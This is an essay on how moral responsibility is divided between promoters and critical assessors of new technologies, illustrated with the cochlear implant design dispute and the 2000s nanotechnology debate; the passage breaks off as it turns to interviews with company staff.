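# The division of moral labour between promoters and critical assessors of new technologies

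## What a division of moral labour is

A division of moral labour is the way a society shares out obligations, and the praise and blame that go with them, among the people and institutions involved in an activity. Sociologists use the phrase mostly about new technologies. In an especially common arrangement, scientists and firms develop the technology and leave governments, ethicists and campaign groups to worry about the consequences. Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, summed up the complaint against this arrangement when he wrote, "Scientists take credit for penicillin, but Society takes the blame for the Bomb."

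The Dutch sociologist Arie Rip gives two readings of the aphorism in *The past and future of RRI* (2014). (RRI is responsible research and innovation, a European policy idea that researchers and firms should consider wider consequences during development.) The unkind reading is that scientists define their job to include the good results of their work and exclude the bad ones. The kinder reading is that they are specialising. Scientists meet their obligation to bring society progress by doing good science, while people who are better qualified, or who bear the risk, look after the social and political side. Everyone may do better overall that way.

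The more charitable reading is that moral work can be divided like any other work. Nordmann (2010), in *Philosophy of technoscience in the regime of vigilance*, compares it to the split between physicists who develop analytic tools and chemists who investigate the properties of matter, where neither group needs to know much about the other's problems. The comparison is limited, because a chemist finds out fairly soon if a tool is faulty, whereas researchers who leave the ethics of their work to others may not learn for decades that nobody has dealt with it.

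Clare Shelley-Egan, who interviewed people in the nanotechnology industry about their responsibilities, defines a division of moral labour as a division of obligations and commitments, together with ideas about who is eligible for praise or blame. The part about praise and blame matters because people can divide these differently from the obligations. In *What does it mean to be a responsible nanoscientist?* (2009), the physicist Richard Jones says many scientists believe that basic research has no moral implications until somebody applies it, and that technologists and industrialists answer for the results, good or bad. Some of them are still happy to take credit for the benefits of past science. In *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (2009), Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues report the same habit among the nanoscientists they studied. These scientists leave the obligations to others but claim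 some of the praise, which is more or less what Ravetz was complaining about.

### Enactors and selectors

Hardly anyone finds it strange that responsibility in road traffic is divided. In an example from *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the car maker is responsible for the car's technical safety, the driver for driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the condition of the roads.

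Suppose the car maker brings out a new model. The maker is an *enactor*, someone who develops or promotes a new technology. The model's investors are enactors too, as is a ministry that subsidises it. A customer comparing the model with a rival's car or with taking the bus is a *selector*, someone who judges a technology from outside, often against alternatives, and may accept, limit or reject it. The safety authority that has to approve the model and the residents' group that wants fewer cars are also selectors. An enactor tends to sort the world into things that help the project and things that hinder it, while a selector has other options and can be less attached to the project.

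The two words describe positions, and people move between them. Greenpeace usually criticises technology from outside, but it was an enactor while its German branch pushed for an environmentally friendly fridge and worked with scientists and a firm to get it made.

*Responsibility for the Environmental Impact of Data-Intensive Research* distinguishes the general responsibilities people have as human beings from the role responsibilities that come with a particular place in society. A division of moral labour assigns role responsibilities, but writers disagree about whether a role can also cancel some general ones. Some hold that knowledge is so valuable to society that the job of producing it overrides certain general responsibilities. Most hold that the researcher's role adds responsibilities, because researchers may be the only people with the expertise to see what their results could do.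 On the first view, scientists can leave concern about the effects of their work to a regulator, whereas on the second they keep some of that responsibility however good the regulator is.

"Responsible" also has two senses, which people mix up. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to ensure that something happens or is prevented, such as a mechanic's duty to check the brakes. *Backward-looking responsibility* is being answerable for something that has already happened, through blame, explanation or liability, as when crash investigators ask who let the car out of the garage. Rip calls these prospective and retrospective responsibility. Often the same person bears both, but not always. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that no inspection could have found, and a mechanic who skips the brake check may go years without being held to account.

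Jones's objection to a European code of conduct shows why it helps to distinguish the senses. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that nanotechnology researchers remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations. Jones thinks this is unfair as a rule about blame. He argues that the effects are very hard to predict at an early stage, that the discoverer may have little influence over how a firm commercialises the discovery, and that the primary responsibility must lie with whoever exposed people to the hazard. He does accept a forward-looking duty to reflect on possible consequences, consider other points of view and warn.

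Working scientists argue about the same thing. *I am Primarily Paid for Publishing…* records discussions among academic life scientists in which a senior researcher said that people in the field were "relatively safe" with regard to society, since consequences are so often hard to anticipate, and that they therefore had no reason to think about them. Younger researchers disagreed among themselves. One said that science is neutral and that its application is politics; another replied that scientists ought to be able to predict uses to some extent and "cannot just wash your hands". The senior researcher's inference looks weak, because the difficulty of foreseeing consequences is a good reason to blame scientists less afterwards but does little to justify not looking for them beforehand.

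### How scientists came to leave the consequences to others

Rip begins his history of the present arrangement with the Italian mathematician Tartaglia, who in 1531 worked out how the angle of a cannon shot determines where the ball lands. Tartaglia considered publishing, but decided that perfecting an art by which people, and Christians in particular, destroy one another could not be acceptable to God or to society, and he burned his papers. Some years later, when Turkish forces were threatening Vienna and northern Italy, he changed his mind and published the work in *Nova Scientia* so that Christian armies could defend themselves better.

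Rip compares Tartaglia's case with one from 2013, when two researchers, Barash and Arnon, reported a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin yet existed. They had consulted several US government agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Homeland Security, and the agencies approved publication on condition that the sequence was left out. In both cases the reasoning was that the knowledge was powerful and could be misused, so it should stay hidden until the situation changed. Tartaglia decided this alone, while Barash and Arnon decided it within an arrangement of journals, advisory boards and agencies, where the discussion was about what was permissible. Nobody in either case speaks of the researcher's responsibility, and in Tartaglia's time the word did not exist.

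Rip places a bargain from the 1660s between the two cases. Robert Hooke's 1663 draft statutes for the new Royal Society, the British scientific academy, defined its business as the improvement of natural knowledge and useful arts by experiment, "not meddling with Divinity, Metaphysics, Moralls, Politicks, Grammer, Rhetorick, or Logick". Rip reads this as an implicit political charter under which scientists could do science if they didn't interfere in society. The bargain gave them a protected space but also confined them to it. The clause is hard to misread, but a clause in a draft is thin evidence for a settlement that Rip finds in France as well as Britain, and he offers it only as one indication.

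The noun "responsibility" came more than a century later, with the earliest dictionary quotations dating from 1782 in French and 1787 in English. The adjective "responsible" is older, but its meaning changed. An English writer of 1698 could describe a large mouth as "not responsible" to so large a body, meaning that the two did not correspond. Rip connects the noun's spread with the emergence of bourgeois society, whose citizens had rights and duties and needed a vocabulary for arguing about them. He complains that historians tend to miss this because they apply the word to earlier periods. One reference work uses "responsible" and "responsibility" throughout its brief sketch of David Hume's ideas, although Hume wrote "blameable" and "answerable". Earlier people could still have the idea that they must answer for what they did, as Tartaglia plainly did. But according to Rip, the new word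 let people discuss who in a society owes what to whom, and so talk about divisions of moral labour.

In the late nineteenth century the bargain became an ideal, the ivory tower. A 1908 article in a Dutch newspaper described it as a merit of science that the equations of the physicist van der Waals had not given anyone an extra slice of bread. The First World War made this detachment harder to maintain, and the atom bomb made it harder still. The physicist James Franck said that scientists could "no longer disclaim direct responsibility" for the use of their discoveries.

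Governments built the split into their own organisation by giving some ministries and agencies the job of promoting technology and others the job of controlling it. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997), Schot and Rip described this division as established and wanted to soften it by involving more people in the design of a technology while it could still change. Much of the problem is timing, because a body whose only task is control tends to get involved late, when firms and other ministries have already invested in the technology.

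### Solid divisions and open ones

Shelley-Egan calls a division of moral labour "solid" when people accept it and act on it. Solidity is useful because the mechanic and the car maker, for example, do not have to renegotiate who looks after the brakes each time a car comes in. It becomes a hindrance when circumstances change, for example because people value precaution more or want a say in decisions that experts used to take alone, and somebody then has to reopen the question of who is responsible for what.

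*Opening up* means treating an accepted division as questionable and changeable, in debate or in practice. The chemical industry is a practical example. Industrialists have long argued that a firm must pursue profit to survive and that the government should deal with the side effects. Rip notes that one still hears this argument, but chemical firms took on part of the job themselves under a programme called Responsible Care. As a result, "good firms" now earn credit for their efforts even when the results are not ideal, and they condemn the "cowboy firms" whose conduct endangers the credibility of the whole sector.

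Outsiders can also force an opening. Davies and colleagues point to funding agencies, venture capitalists and insurers, who do not develop a technology but can attach conditions to their money or cover. They also point to codes of conduct, because others can hold signatories to what they signed. Industry's reluctance to sign broadly worded codes suggests that firms understand this.

Opening up a division of moral labour does not necessarily improve it. A job can be left undone, as when a code of conduct relies on civil society groups to call firms to account and the groups have neither the time nor the wish to do it. The division can also become fixed again in a form that suits the enactor. Rip imagines a developer who consulted the public early on, as the new rules required, and who therefore cannot be blameworthy for anything that happens afterwards, even though the consultation was only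 a formality.

So we need to be able to judge whether a given division is a good one, which Rip calls a question of *second-order ethics*. Second-order ethics examines whether the arrangements within which people make their first-order choices are justified. In Tartaglia's case, the first-order question is whether he was right to burn his papers, and the second-order question is why that decision should have been his rather than a prince's or a committee's.

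Rip gives no test for a good division of moral labour, saying that no criteria are given in advance and that people have to work them out during the inquiry. Competence is one obvious criterion, and it favours keeping some division. A reader who replied to Jones online observed that scientists have no training in social inquiry, are too enthusiastic about their own work to be its best critics, and rarely have the time. Jones adds that many scientists have little power over what becomes of their results, so too much stress on the individual could distract from making institutions responsible. Both he and the reader still reject the idea that basic research is morally insulated. Davies and colleagues reach a similar position, holding that some division is necessary but that nobody should assume an inherited one is still adequate.

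Competence alone cannot settle who should do which moral work, because the competent party may not do it. The philosopher Thomas Douglas notes in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* that an ideal division depends on scientists and regulators both doing their part, and that if one side does not, it is no longer clear that the other should keep to its own share.

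To judge a division of moral labour in practice, one needs to know who promotes the technology, who assesses it, and whether the same organisation does both. It also matters what the assessor can find out and what it can do about it. Garud and Ahlstrom found in *Technology assessment* that insiders and outsiders assess health care technologies differently, and an outsider may depend on the developer for evidence or have no power except to complain. Early warnings are especially awkward because hardly anyone can tell at that stage whether they are significant, and promoters may treat the people who give them as a nuisance. Finally, one needs to know what makes the arrangement change, such as an accident, a new law, a shift in what the public will tolerate, or the discovery that the party everyone was relying on had not been doing its share.

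## Cochlear implants: two ways of judging one device

Raghu Garud and David Ahlstrom, two management scholars, studied how people judged the cochlear implant while it was still new. They distinguished insiders, the researchers who built implants, from outsiders, the people who had to decide whether to fund, approve or use them. Rip and others later adapted this distinction into the one between enactors and selectors.

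Cells in the cochlea, a spiral chamber in the inner ear, normally turn sound into signals in the auditory nerve. In many deaf people these cells are missing or do not work, and a cochlear implant bypasses them. The patient wears a microphone and a speech processor, which converts sound into electrical pulses, and one or more electrodes inside the ear pass the pulses directly to the nerve.

Early researchers disagreed about how many electrodes a patient needed. The cochlea sorts sound by pitch, with high notes exciting nerve fibres near its entrance and low notes exciting those near its tip. A single-channel implant can convey the rhythm and loudness of speech, but it does not reproduce this sorting. A multichannel implant sends different parts of the signal to different places along the cochlea, which should make speech more intelligible. But its electrodes also reach much deeper into the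 cochlea, and opponents worried about the damage they might do.

William House, a Los Angeles ear surgeon, championed the single-channel design and began implanting patients in 1961. A French team had placed an electrode on the auditory nerve in 1957, but *William F. House* notes that some people do not count this as a true cochlear implant because the electrode was outside the cochlea. The American company 3M bought the rights to House's device. Graeme Clark led the multichannel work in Melbourne. According to *From Silence to Sound*, many of his colleagues told him that the idea was futile and that operating on the inner ear would be reckless. His team implanted its first prototype in 1978. ENTtoday's *milestones in development of cochlear implant technology* records that it had 20 electrodes. The pacemaker manufacturer Nucleus later set up a company, Cochlear, based on the work.

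### Progress on one path, or a choice between several

Garud and Ahlstrom start with insiders, who judge a device by following one technical path and measuring progress along it. If a patient who has heard nothing for ten years can now hear a doorbell, the device has improved that patient's life, and the next version should do better. Henkel (2013), in *History of the Cochlear Implant*, quotes Richard Miyamoto, an academic who worked with the early implants, as recalling that patients "kept doing better than they should have". A researcher with that experience will treat a disappointing result as something to fix in the next version. This attitude is sensible when a technology takes decades to mature. Few people would have worked on implants long enough to improve them if they had given up each time a hearing aid did better.

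Outsiders have no particular technological path to defend, so they compare the implant with its alternatives. At a 1973 conference at the University of California, San Francisco, researchers proposed systematic tests of implants against the main substitutes: hearing aids, visual aids and devices that turn sound into vibrations on the skin. Hearing a doorbell through an implant looks less impressive in such a comparison, because a vibrating device could perhaps alert the same patient without surgery. Outsiders also have little reason to credit the implant for its progress so far, or for how good its developers expect it to be in ten years.

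Insiders can fail to notice when a rival approach overtakes theirs, while outsiders can reject a young technology because it performs worse than a mature one. Rejecting cochlear implants for that reason would have been a serious mistake, since SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, reports that at least 1 million people use them today.

Finally, Garud and Ahlstrom argue that the two sides cannot ignore each other for long. Insiders need the outsiders' money and approval, and outsiders have nothing to test without access to the insiders' patients and devices. When the two sides meet, their different standards of evidence conflict, and Garud and Ahlstrom hold that this conflict affects which technology people end up choosing.

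Rip added that the insider, or enactor, pictures the world in rings around the product, with business partners and customers closest, then regulators, then the wider public. He calls this view concentric. Each ring looks like a barrier that the product has to get through. The developer of an implant would first have to win over surgeons who think the operation reckless, then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, then insurers, and finally any deaf people who do not want one. A developer who sees other people's judgments as obstacles can easily stop asking whether the FDA, for example, might be right.

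### How a test can take the side of a design

The two camps also disagreed about what to test, which made it hard for testing to settle such disputes. Garud and Rappa (1994) used the same history in *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Technology Evolution* to explain how this kind of disagreement arises. Their model connects what researchers believe is feasible, the devices they build and the routines they use to evaluate those devices.

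AcaWiki's *A socio-cognitive model of technology evolution*, a reader's summary, breaks the model into six links, one in each direction between beliefs and devices, beliefs and tests, and tests and devices. Researchers' beliefs guide what they build, and the specialised skills they gain by building it commit them further to those beliefs. Researchers also turn their beliefs into tests, and the results then shape what they believe. Tests give some devices legitimacy and weed out others, while existing devices influence the standards that testers adopt.

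How people tested implants depended on what they believed a deaf person needs. Some thought any useful sound was worthwhile, so they tested whether patients could recognise everyday noises and whether the implant helped them to lip-read. Those who thought the point was to understand speech used *open-set* tests, in which the patient hears words or sentences without lip-reading and without a list of possible answers.

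Results from London show how much depended on this choice. In the 1980s a team at University College Hospital fitted patients with a British single-channel device. *Cochlear implants in the United Kingdom* reports that all of the first 30 patients gained a useful awareness of environmental sounds, but none could understand open-set speech without lip-reading. A team could spend years publishing only the result it thought mattered, without reporting anything false.

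Researchers design a test to judge a device, and over time the test reinforces the beliefs that led them to design it. Garud and Rappa call this process inversion. Researchers come to see claims from people who use the same test as relevant, and claims from people who use a different one as noise. Multichannel researchers were therefore insiders too. They could easily see the limits of House's device, but they used a test on which they expected their own design to do well.

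The model leaves researchers in an uncomfortable position. They have to believe in their own path strongly enough to make progress and persuade others, while being willing to give up that belief if the field settles on tests that go against them. Garud and Rappa think that how well researchers manage this can decide who wins.

### Bringing the two sides together

Garud and Ahlstrom pay particular attention to the occasions that brought insiders and outsiders into contact, which Rip and others call *bridging events*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, supported an early one, the 1973 conference, and then invited laboratories to propose ways of evaluating patients who already had implants. Robert Bilger's group at the University of Pittsburgh won the contract in 1975 and examined 13 people with devices developed by House and by another pioneer,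 Robin Michelson.

Bilger's team found that nobody had collected systematic data for comparing patients' performance. Bilger described much of the insiders' evidence as anecdotal, mainly patients' reports of their own experiences. According to ENTtoday, the 1977 report nevertheless helped the insiders by giving implants credibility and leading to NIH support for research. A sceptical outsider's findings are more persuasive than an enthusiastic developer's, even when the outsider finds less benefit.

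The FDA then approved both designs. It received Nucleus's application for its multichannel implant on 31 May 1984, according to the FDA record *Implant, Cochlear*. While that application was pending, the agency approved the 3M/House single-channel device on 26 November 1984. It approved the Nucleus device on 31 October 1985. The law required each device to be reasonably safe and effective, so a device could be approved without being better than its rival.

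The agency also had to work out what to measure, since it had little experience with such devices. Henkel reports that 3M asked Miyamoto to present its evidence to the FDA, and that the FDA later hired him as a consultant to help develop testing benchmarks. The FDA's choice was understandable, since hardly anyone else knew enough, but it meant that an outside assessor's standards came partly from someone who had presented 3M's case.

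In 1988 the NIH held a consensus conference, at which an independent panel hears evidence from specialists and then writes a joint statement. The panel cautiously preferred multichannel implants for adults. *Evaluation of five different cochlear implant designs* (Tyler, Abbas and colleagues, 1988), published that October, provided stronger comparative evidence. It reported the results of giving the same tests to 54 adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak, 15 with one of two single-channel devices and 39 with one of three multichannel devices. Most of the multichannel users could understand some speech by sound alone. The multichannel group also did better than the single-channel group on the measures that advocates of single-channel devices favoured, which were help with lip-reading and recognition of environmental sounds.

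This last result is why the study was so damaging to the single-channel side. If multichannel users had done better only on open-set speech, House's supporters could have replied that speech was the wrong test. The comparison did have weaknesses, since the participants already had their implants, so the devices were not randomly assigned, and one of the five groups had only two people.

The argument was over by the time a second NIH panel met in 1995. Its statement, *Cochlear Implants in Adults and Children* (1995), said that single-channel implants rarely let people understand open-set speech and that multichannel devices had become widely accepted. Innolitics' *3M BRAND COCHLEAR IMPLANT SYSTEM/HOUSE DESIGN*, a copy of the FDA's record, now lists Cochlear Americas, the American arm of House's competitor, as the applicant for the old approval.

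The choice between implant designs depended on more than test results. *Single and Multichannel Cochlear Prostheses*, a paper from the time of the dispute, complained that commercial concerns, private philanthropies, funding agencies, professional politics and publicity were complicating the move to better designs. Test comparisons also stopped being decisive once fewer designs remained. Two of the early multichannel systems processed speech in radically different ways, yet *Cochlear Implants*, a report from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), describes their users' performance as remarkably similar.

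The 1995 panel admitted that the field still had no agreed definition of a successful implant user. Researchers at the Center for Neurosciences (2026), a clinic in Tucson, reported in May that the standard speech tests poorly predicted how satisfied patients were with their implants. The speech test helped multichannel designs win, but relying on it may have led the whole field to overlook other things that matter to patients.

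### What the developers could be blamed for

All this makes it harder to blame developers for their optimism. House's supporters had money and reputation at stake, but they could overrate their device without being dishonest. They had watched patients improve, and their tests confirmed it. If told to be more self-critical, they would probably have run the same tests more carefully and got the same answer. The outsiders had a different problem that good intentions would not have solved either, because the data Bilger needed for a comparison did not exist.

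The history gives some support to this pessimism about exhortation. Researchers were calling for standardised comparison in 1973, with NIH backing, but Tyler and colleagues did not publish their uniform test of five designs until fifteen years later. In the meantime, the things that helped were funding for an evaluator who had no device of his own, access to the developers' patients, and a public occasion on which both sides had to face the same results.

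A developer's forward-looking responsibility in such a case is to let other people test the device, on measures the developer did not choose, early enough for the results to matter. Backward-looking responsibility changes as the evidence comes in. It would be harsh to blame someone for backing a single-channel implant in 1975, when nobody had good comparative data. After 1988 that excuse was much weaker, because a developer who still relied only on recognition of everyday sounds would have been ignoring published evidence.

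### The question that neither side tested

Cochlear implants were unusually easy to compare. The people who took the risk also stood to benefit, the effects showed up within months, and 54 volunteers were enough to reveal a large difference. Many technologies harm people who never chose to use them, sometimes decades later, so no clinic can compare them this way. Garud and Rappa's model may also not apply in fields where safety matters less and regulators give tests less weight, according to AcaWiki's summary. And since this is a single case with a clear winner, we can't learn from it how often insiders and outsiders meet without settling anything.

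A more basic limitation is that both sides assumed more hearing was better. Many Deaf people, who capitalise the word to mark membership of a community with its own language and culture, disagree. They regard deafness as a way of life conducted in sign language and object to treating it as a defect that surgeons should correct.

The objection was strongest for children, who cannot decide for themselves. *New Criteria of Indication and Selection of Patients to Cochlear Implant* recounts that House's institute implanted its first child, a nine-year-old boy, in 1980. In June 1990 the FDA approved the Nucleus implant for children aged two and over, and by the mid-1990s surgeons were implanting more children than adults. The National Association of the Deaf, the leading organisation of deaf Americans, condemned the 1990 decision. Critics feared that a child who received an implant and years of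 speech training would grow up without sign language and might not become fluent in spoken language either.

The critics wanted to know how the life of a child with an implant would compare with that of a deaf child who grew up signing. None of the tests in the dispute between the two designs could show this, because a recognition score measures how much a child hears through the device. The 1995 panel acknowledged the value of bilingual approaches but did not directly address sign language, because the conference was about implant technology. It reported that children who trained in speech and listening spoke much more intelligibly than children whose teaching relied on signing, as one would expect when the measure is speech. The panel had no data on how implants affected children's cognitive or academic development, and it noted that few studies had used language as an outcome.

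On the concentric view, Deaf critics are the outermost barrier, people whom the developers have yet to persuade. The outside assessors did little better. Bilger, the FDA and the NIH panels were all independent enough to say that a device did not work, but none of them had the job of asking whether a deaf child needed one. This omission can still affect families. SAPIENS describes a case in India where medical experts had told parents that an implant was the only way for their child to have a full life. Nobody had told them about Indian Sign Language, and they now faced paying for a new processor because the manufacturer was making the old one obsolete.

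## Nanotechnology: leaving the ethics to others

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a red blood cell is about 7,000 nanometres across. Materials can behave differently at this scale. Some insulators start to conduct electricity, and some substances change colour or become soluble. The word covers otherwise unrelated work, including computer chips, medicines and window coatings, and some of it is old. Swiss Re's *Nanotechnology*, a 2004 report by a company that insures other insurers, recounts that tyre makers in the 1920s added carbon black to their rubber without realising that its tiny particles were what made the tyres last longer. Scientists did not have microscopes good enough to see and move such particles individually until the 1980s.

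The debate about nanotechnology, which ran from about 2000 to 2010, began when most of the technology was still only promised. Unlike the debate about cochlear implants, where there were patients to test, it was largely about the future. Sociologists and philosophers could watch promoters and critics divide up the moral work as they argued.

### Promises and calls for a halt

The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. According to *Roundtable on Nanotechnology Commercialization*, a speech published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government had invested more than $5 billion in nanotechnology research by about 2007. Phillip Bond, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology, was one of its keenest promoters. In a 2002 speech published by NIST, *Building Partnerships to Achieve the Promise of Newer Technology*, he said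 that nanotechnology and related fields might make "the blind see, the lame walk, the deaf hear", cure cancer and end hunger. He also warned that terrorists could use them to kill millions, and he urged his audience to start thinking about the ethical questions at once. His reasons were partly commercial, since public resistance had already held up genetically modified food.

The ETC Group, which had campaigned against GM crops, first called for a moratorium in the summer of 2002. Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* records that the group wanted heads of state to declare it at that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. In January 2003 the group published an 80-page report, *The Big Down*. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group now wanted to stop both all research on molecular manufacturing and the commercial production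 of new nanomaterials.

Molecular manufacturing, an idea associated with the American engineer Eric Drexler, would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. These machines might also copy themselves and, in the worst case, consume all living matter as raw material, leaving a "grey goo". The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) lists the computer scientist Bill Joy, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama among those who wanted to stop before anything like that became possible.

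The worry about nanomaterials was more mundane. ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (April 2003) pointed out that manufacturers were already putting nanoparticles in sunscreens, including some for babies. Regulators did not test the small version of a substance if they had already approved the larger one, even though manufacturers made it small so that it would behave differently. Two recent studies had found that carbon nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice.

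Critics of the moratorium tended to treat the two demands as one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group interested in Drexler's ideas, replied in Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown would drive research underground and create a dangerous black market. This is a serious objection to banning molecular manufacturing, if such manufacturing is possible at all, but it is weaker for products such as untested sunscreen, which seem unlikely to attract a black market.

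More moderate critics did not get a much better reception. In 2003 Greenpeace UK published a fairly balanced report on the opportunities and risks of nanotechnology. Greenpeace proposed a moratorium on releasing engineered nanoparticles into the environment but admitted that this would be "impractical and probably damaging". It mainly wanted industry to behave responsibly and pay for more research on environmental risks. The director of an American policy institute and the head of a nanotechnology trade association nevertheless accused Greenpeace of "industrial terrorism".

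The public was not especially worried at this point. *New Technologies* (Moore, 2003), an address by an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, reported that more than half of Europeans and about a third of Americans said they did not know whether nanotechnology would make the future better or worse. Moore worried that the GM dispute might repeat itself. She recommended more research into hazards, partly because it is cheaper to find problems before industry has invested, and partly because "looking" for problems would itself build public confidence. She also advised companies to sell the "cool" and life-saving products first and leave the "yuckier" ones for later.

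### How particle risk became respectable

Swiss Re published its report in May 2004. An insurer is an unusual selector because it gains nothing by opposing a technology but may have to pay if the technology hurts people. Swiss Re noted that nanotechnology products were already on sale and that existing policies generally covered them, so insurers were carrying a risk that nobody had estimated.

Swiss Re considered it certain that some nanoparticles pass from the lungs into the bloodstream, and it cited laboratory reports of particles in the brain. It added that the mere presence of particles is not a threat, and that hardly any long-term or toxicological studies existed to show whether they did harm. It also observed that the political debate had focused on nano-robots, while real materials attracted little attention. It limited its report to particles and materials because these might one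 day lead to liability claims.

The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip date the end of the quarrel over particles to the wide acceptance of this report. Before then, promoters had disputed the critics' right to raise the subject. Afterwards, governments funded research on particle risk and began looking into regulation. ETC Group's *Nanotech* (2004), from July of that year, reported that people in Europe and North America were openly discussing the risks, "in sharp contrast" to the year before.

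It is hard to say how much of this was Swiss Re's doing. Congress had passed a nanotechnology law in 2003 that called for attention to ethical and environmental concerns, and Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their own report in 2004. Still, promoters could not easily dismiss an insurer as hostile to technology. ETC Group's *Nano Risk Governance* notes that the company was, unsurprisingly, concerned about risks that might cost it money, which was probably why people in industry listened.

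With acceptance, the debate narrowed from whether nanoparticles might be a new kind of hazard, and whether anyone needed them, to how large the risk was, a question for toxicologists, regulators and underwriters. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, later suggested that insurers review their policy terms carefully and consider excluding losses from reduced property values. Greenpeace UK and some of the more concerned scientists saw that the question of whether the products were desirable was disappearing from discussion.

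Even the technical question was harder than it seemed. Regulators often set limits by mass, but dividing a gram of material into particles a tenth as wide gives a thousand times as many particles with ten times the total surface area, so a limit that is safe for coarse material may not be safe for fine material. Nordmann complains that officials kept assuming they could extend familiar methods to such cases, only to find that firm answers were years away and would each apply to only one material. He thinks they should have admitted that they could not wait for the usual kind of knowledge.

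### A familiar order of argument

In 2007 Swierstra and Rip argued that little in the ethical debate about nanotechnology was specific to nanotechnology. People use much the same moral arguments about every new technology, and one argument tends to provoke the next.

A promoter begins by promising that the technology will have good consequences. Critics can attack this promise in several ways. They can doubt that the technology will work, as the chemist Richard Smalley did when he objected that a molecular assembler would have "fat" and "sticky" fingers. Drexler usually answered that living cells already assemble molecules. Critics can also say that the technology's drawbacks will outweigh its benefits, or deny that the promised benefit is a benefit, as many Deaf people did with cochlear implants.

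This last objection takes the argument beyond consequences. Tiny sensors might improve security, but people also have a right to privacy. Nanotechnology might make everyone richer while widening the gap between rich and poor countries, which raises a question of justice. A sensor that monitors the body around the clock may be welcome in a hospital, but it is less clear that healthy people would live better wearing one at home. Swierstra and Rip call this last kind of argument, about how people should want to live, an argument from the *good life*.

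Promoters can answer arguments about rights and justice by saying that another right matters more, or that the benefits will trickle down to the poor. They seldom answer arguments about the good life directly. Instead they treat them as private beliefs that people may hold but should not impose on others. Public discussion then returns to consequences, particularly harms that experts can measure. This permits a simple division of moral labour, in which developers may continue their work as long as they are willing to consider side-effects.

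The retreat to side-effects has a good reason behind it as well as a self-serving one. People who will never agree about the good life can still agree that lung damage is bad, and a government needs some basis for acting. But the retreat favours developers. They can usually describe a benefit precisely because they have a customer in mind, whereas the harm may come decades later to people nobody can yet identify. Unless the law says otherwise, as it does for new medicines, critics have to show that the harm is likely. Promoters may also treat a mere question about side-effects as opposition, and so turn the person who asked it into a real opponent.

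Swierstra and Rip also describe an argument about novelty. Promoters seeking money call the technology revolutionary. Critics reply that if it is so new, nobody knows what it will do. Promoters then argue that it is not so new, since soot and diesel exhaust, for example, have always contained nanoparticles.

Swierstra and Rip drew this pattern from examples and did not count how often debates follow it. They acknowledge that some debates start at a different point, such as the one about stem cells, where people raised objections of principle early. The history of particle risk fits the pattern well, but Swierstra and Rip already knew that history when they wrote.

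### Would it be unethical to stop?

Bond made the opening promise in an unusually pure form. Nanobot's *Bond* (2003), an eyewitness account of a speech to business leaders in Chicago, reports him as saying that a moratorium on research would be not just wrong but "unethical". He gave the full argument at a Swiss Re workshop in December 2004, saying that nanotechnology could feed the hungry, clean up pollution, eradicate diseases, and enable the blind to see and the deaf to hear. Given all this, he asked, "how can a choice to halt be anything other than unethical?"

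Bond was right that delay does harm, and critics of technology do sometimes talk as though it didn't. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, holding it up for two years means 2,000 people die who would have been saved, and those who demanded the delay owe the victims an explanation.

However, Bond counted possible benefits as certain, although he had said in his 2002 speech that near-term developments would probably be incremental and that nanotechnology was more about his daughters' future than his own. He also treated nanotechnology as a single thing that must be either halted or allowed to continue. Taking a sunscreen off the shelves until it has been tested does not delay treatments for blindness. His argument is stronger against the ETC Group's broader demands, because stopping laboratory work on new particles could well have delayed useful medicines.

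The argument also works for any technology whose promoter promises enough. The larger the promise, the worse it seems to stop development, so the promoter who exaggerates most would have the strongest moral case for being left alone.

Critics had accused the promoters of irresponsibility, and Bond replied that the irresponsible people were those who wanted to stop. His job was to promote American technology, although under the usual division of moral labour a government official might be expected to judge between promoters and critics. He told the Chicago audience that society was susceptible to a "virus of fear" that could lead to restrictive laws and less funding, and that addressing the legitimate ethical issues early was "a business proposition". The journalist Howard Lovy, who wrote the account, doubted that Bond would have said so much about ethics if the ETC Group and Greenpeace had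 not raised the alarm.

Bond's advice on handling the public had a similar weakness. In April 2004 he told Lovy (2004), in *Commerce's call to nano arms*, that one should first accept that people have a right to be concerned about health and the environment, and then "look at the real data", but a month later Swiss Re reported that there were hardly any such data.

### Promising more than is reasonable

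Swierstra and Rip propose that promoters should not exaggerate without reason, but they concede that there usually is a reason. Researchers compete for money, and someone who promises only what is likely may lose funding to someone who promises a miracle, and then be unable to deliver even the likely thing. Bond did not want nanotechnology to become a bubble, but he said in 2002 that mixing hype with hope "gets budgets passed".

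Rip had seen the same thing in the Netherlands in the 1980s, when biotechnology was fashionable. Biochemists and molecular biologists made strong claims about it and relabelled their existing research to qualify for biotechnology funding. Microbiologists and chemical engineers, who were closer to the practice of biotechnology, were more modest. Twenty years later, Swiss Re complained that people often described materials larger than 100 nanometres as nanotechnology to attract attention and research funds.

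Exaggeration does harm even when nobody believes all of it. It can draw money away from researchers who described their prospects honestly, and opponents can later quote the promises to discredit the promoters. If, as Bond argued, the promised benefits make it wrong to stop, then a claim first made to win a grant becomes a reason for others not to interfere. Individual researchers can do little about this without losing out to competitors. Funding bodies can help by rewarding more careful claims, although Bond's remark suggests that the people who controlled the budgets also found the hype useful.

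### Ordinary until somebody mentions a ban

Clare Shelley-Egan wanted to know how people inside companies talked, as opposed to a politician making speeches, as Bond was. She and her colleagues interviewed staff at large multinationals: a chemical company, two semiconductor companies, a food and drinks company, and a conglomerate that included a food business. They first asked how each company had become involved in nanotechnology and what it thought about responsible innovation.

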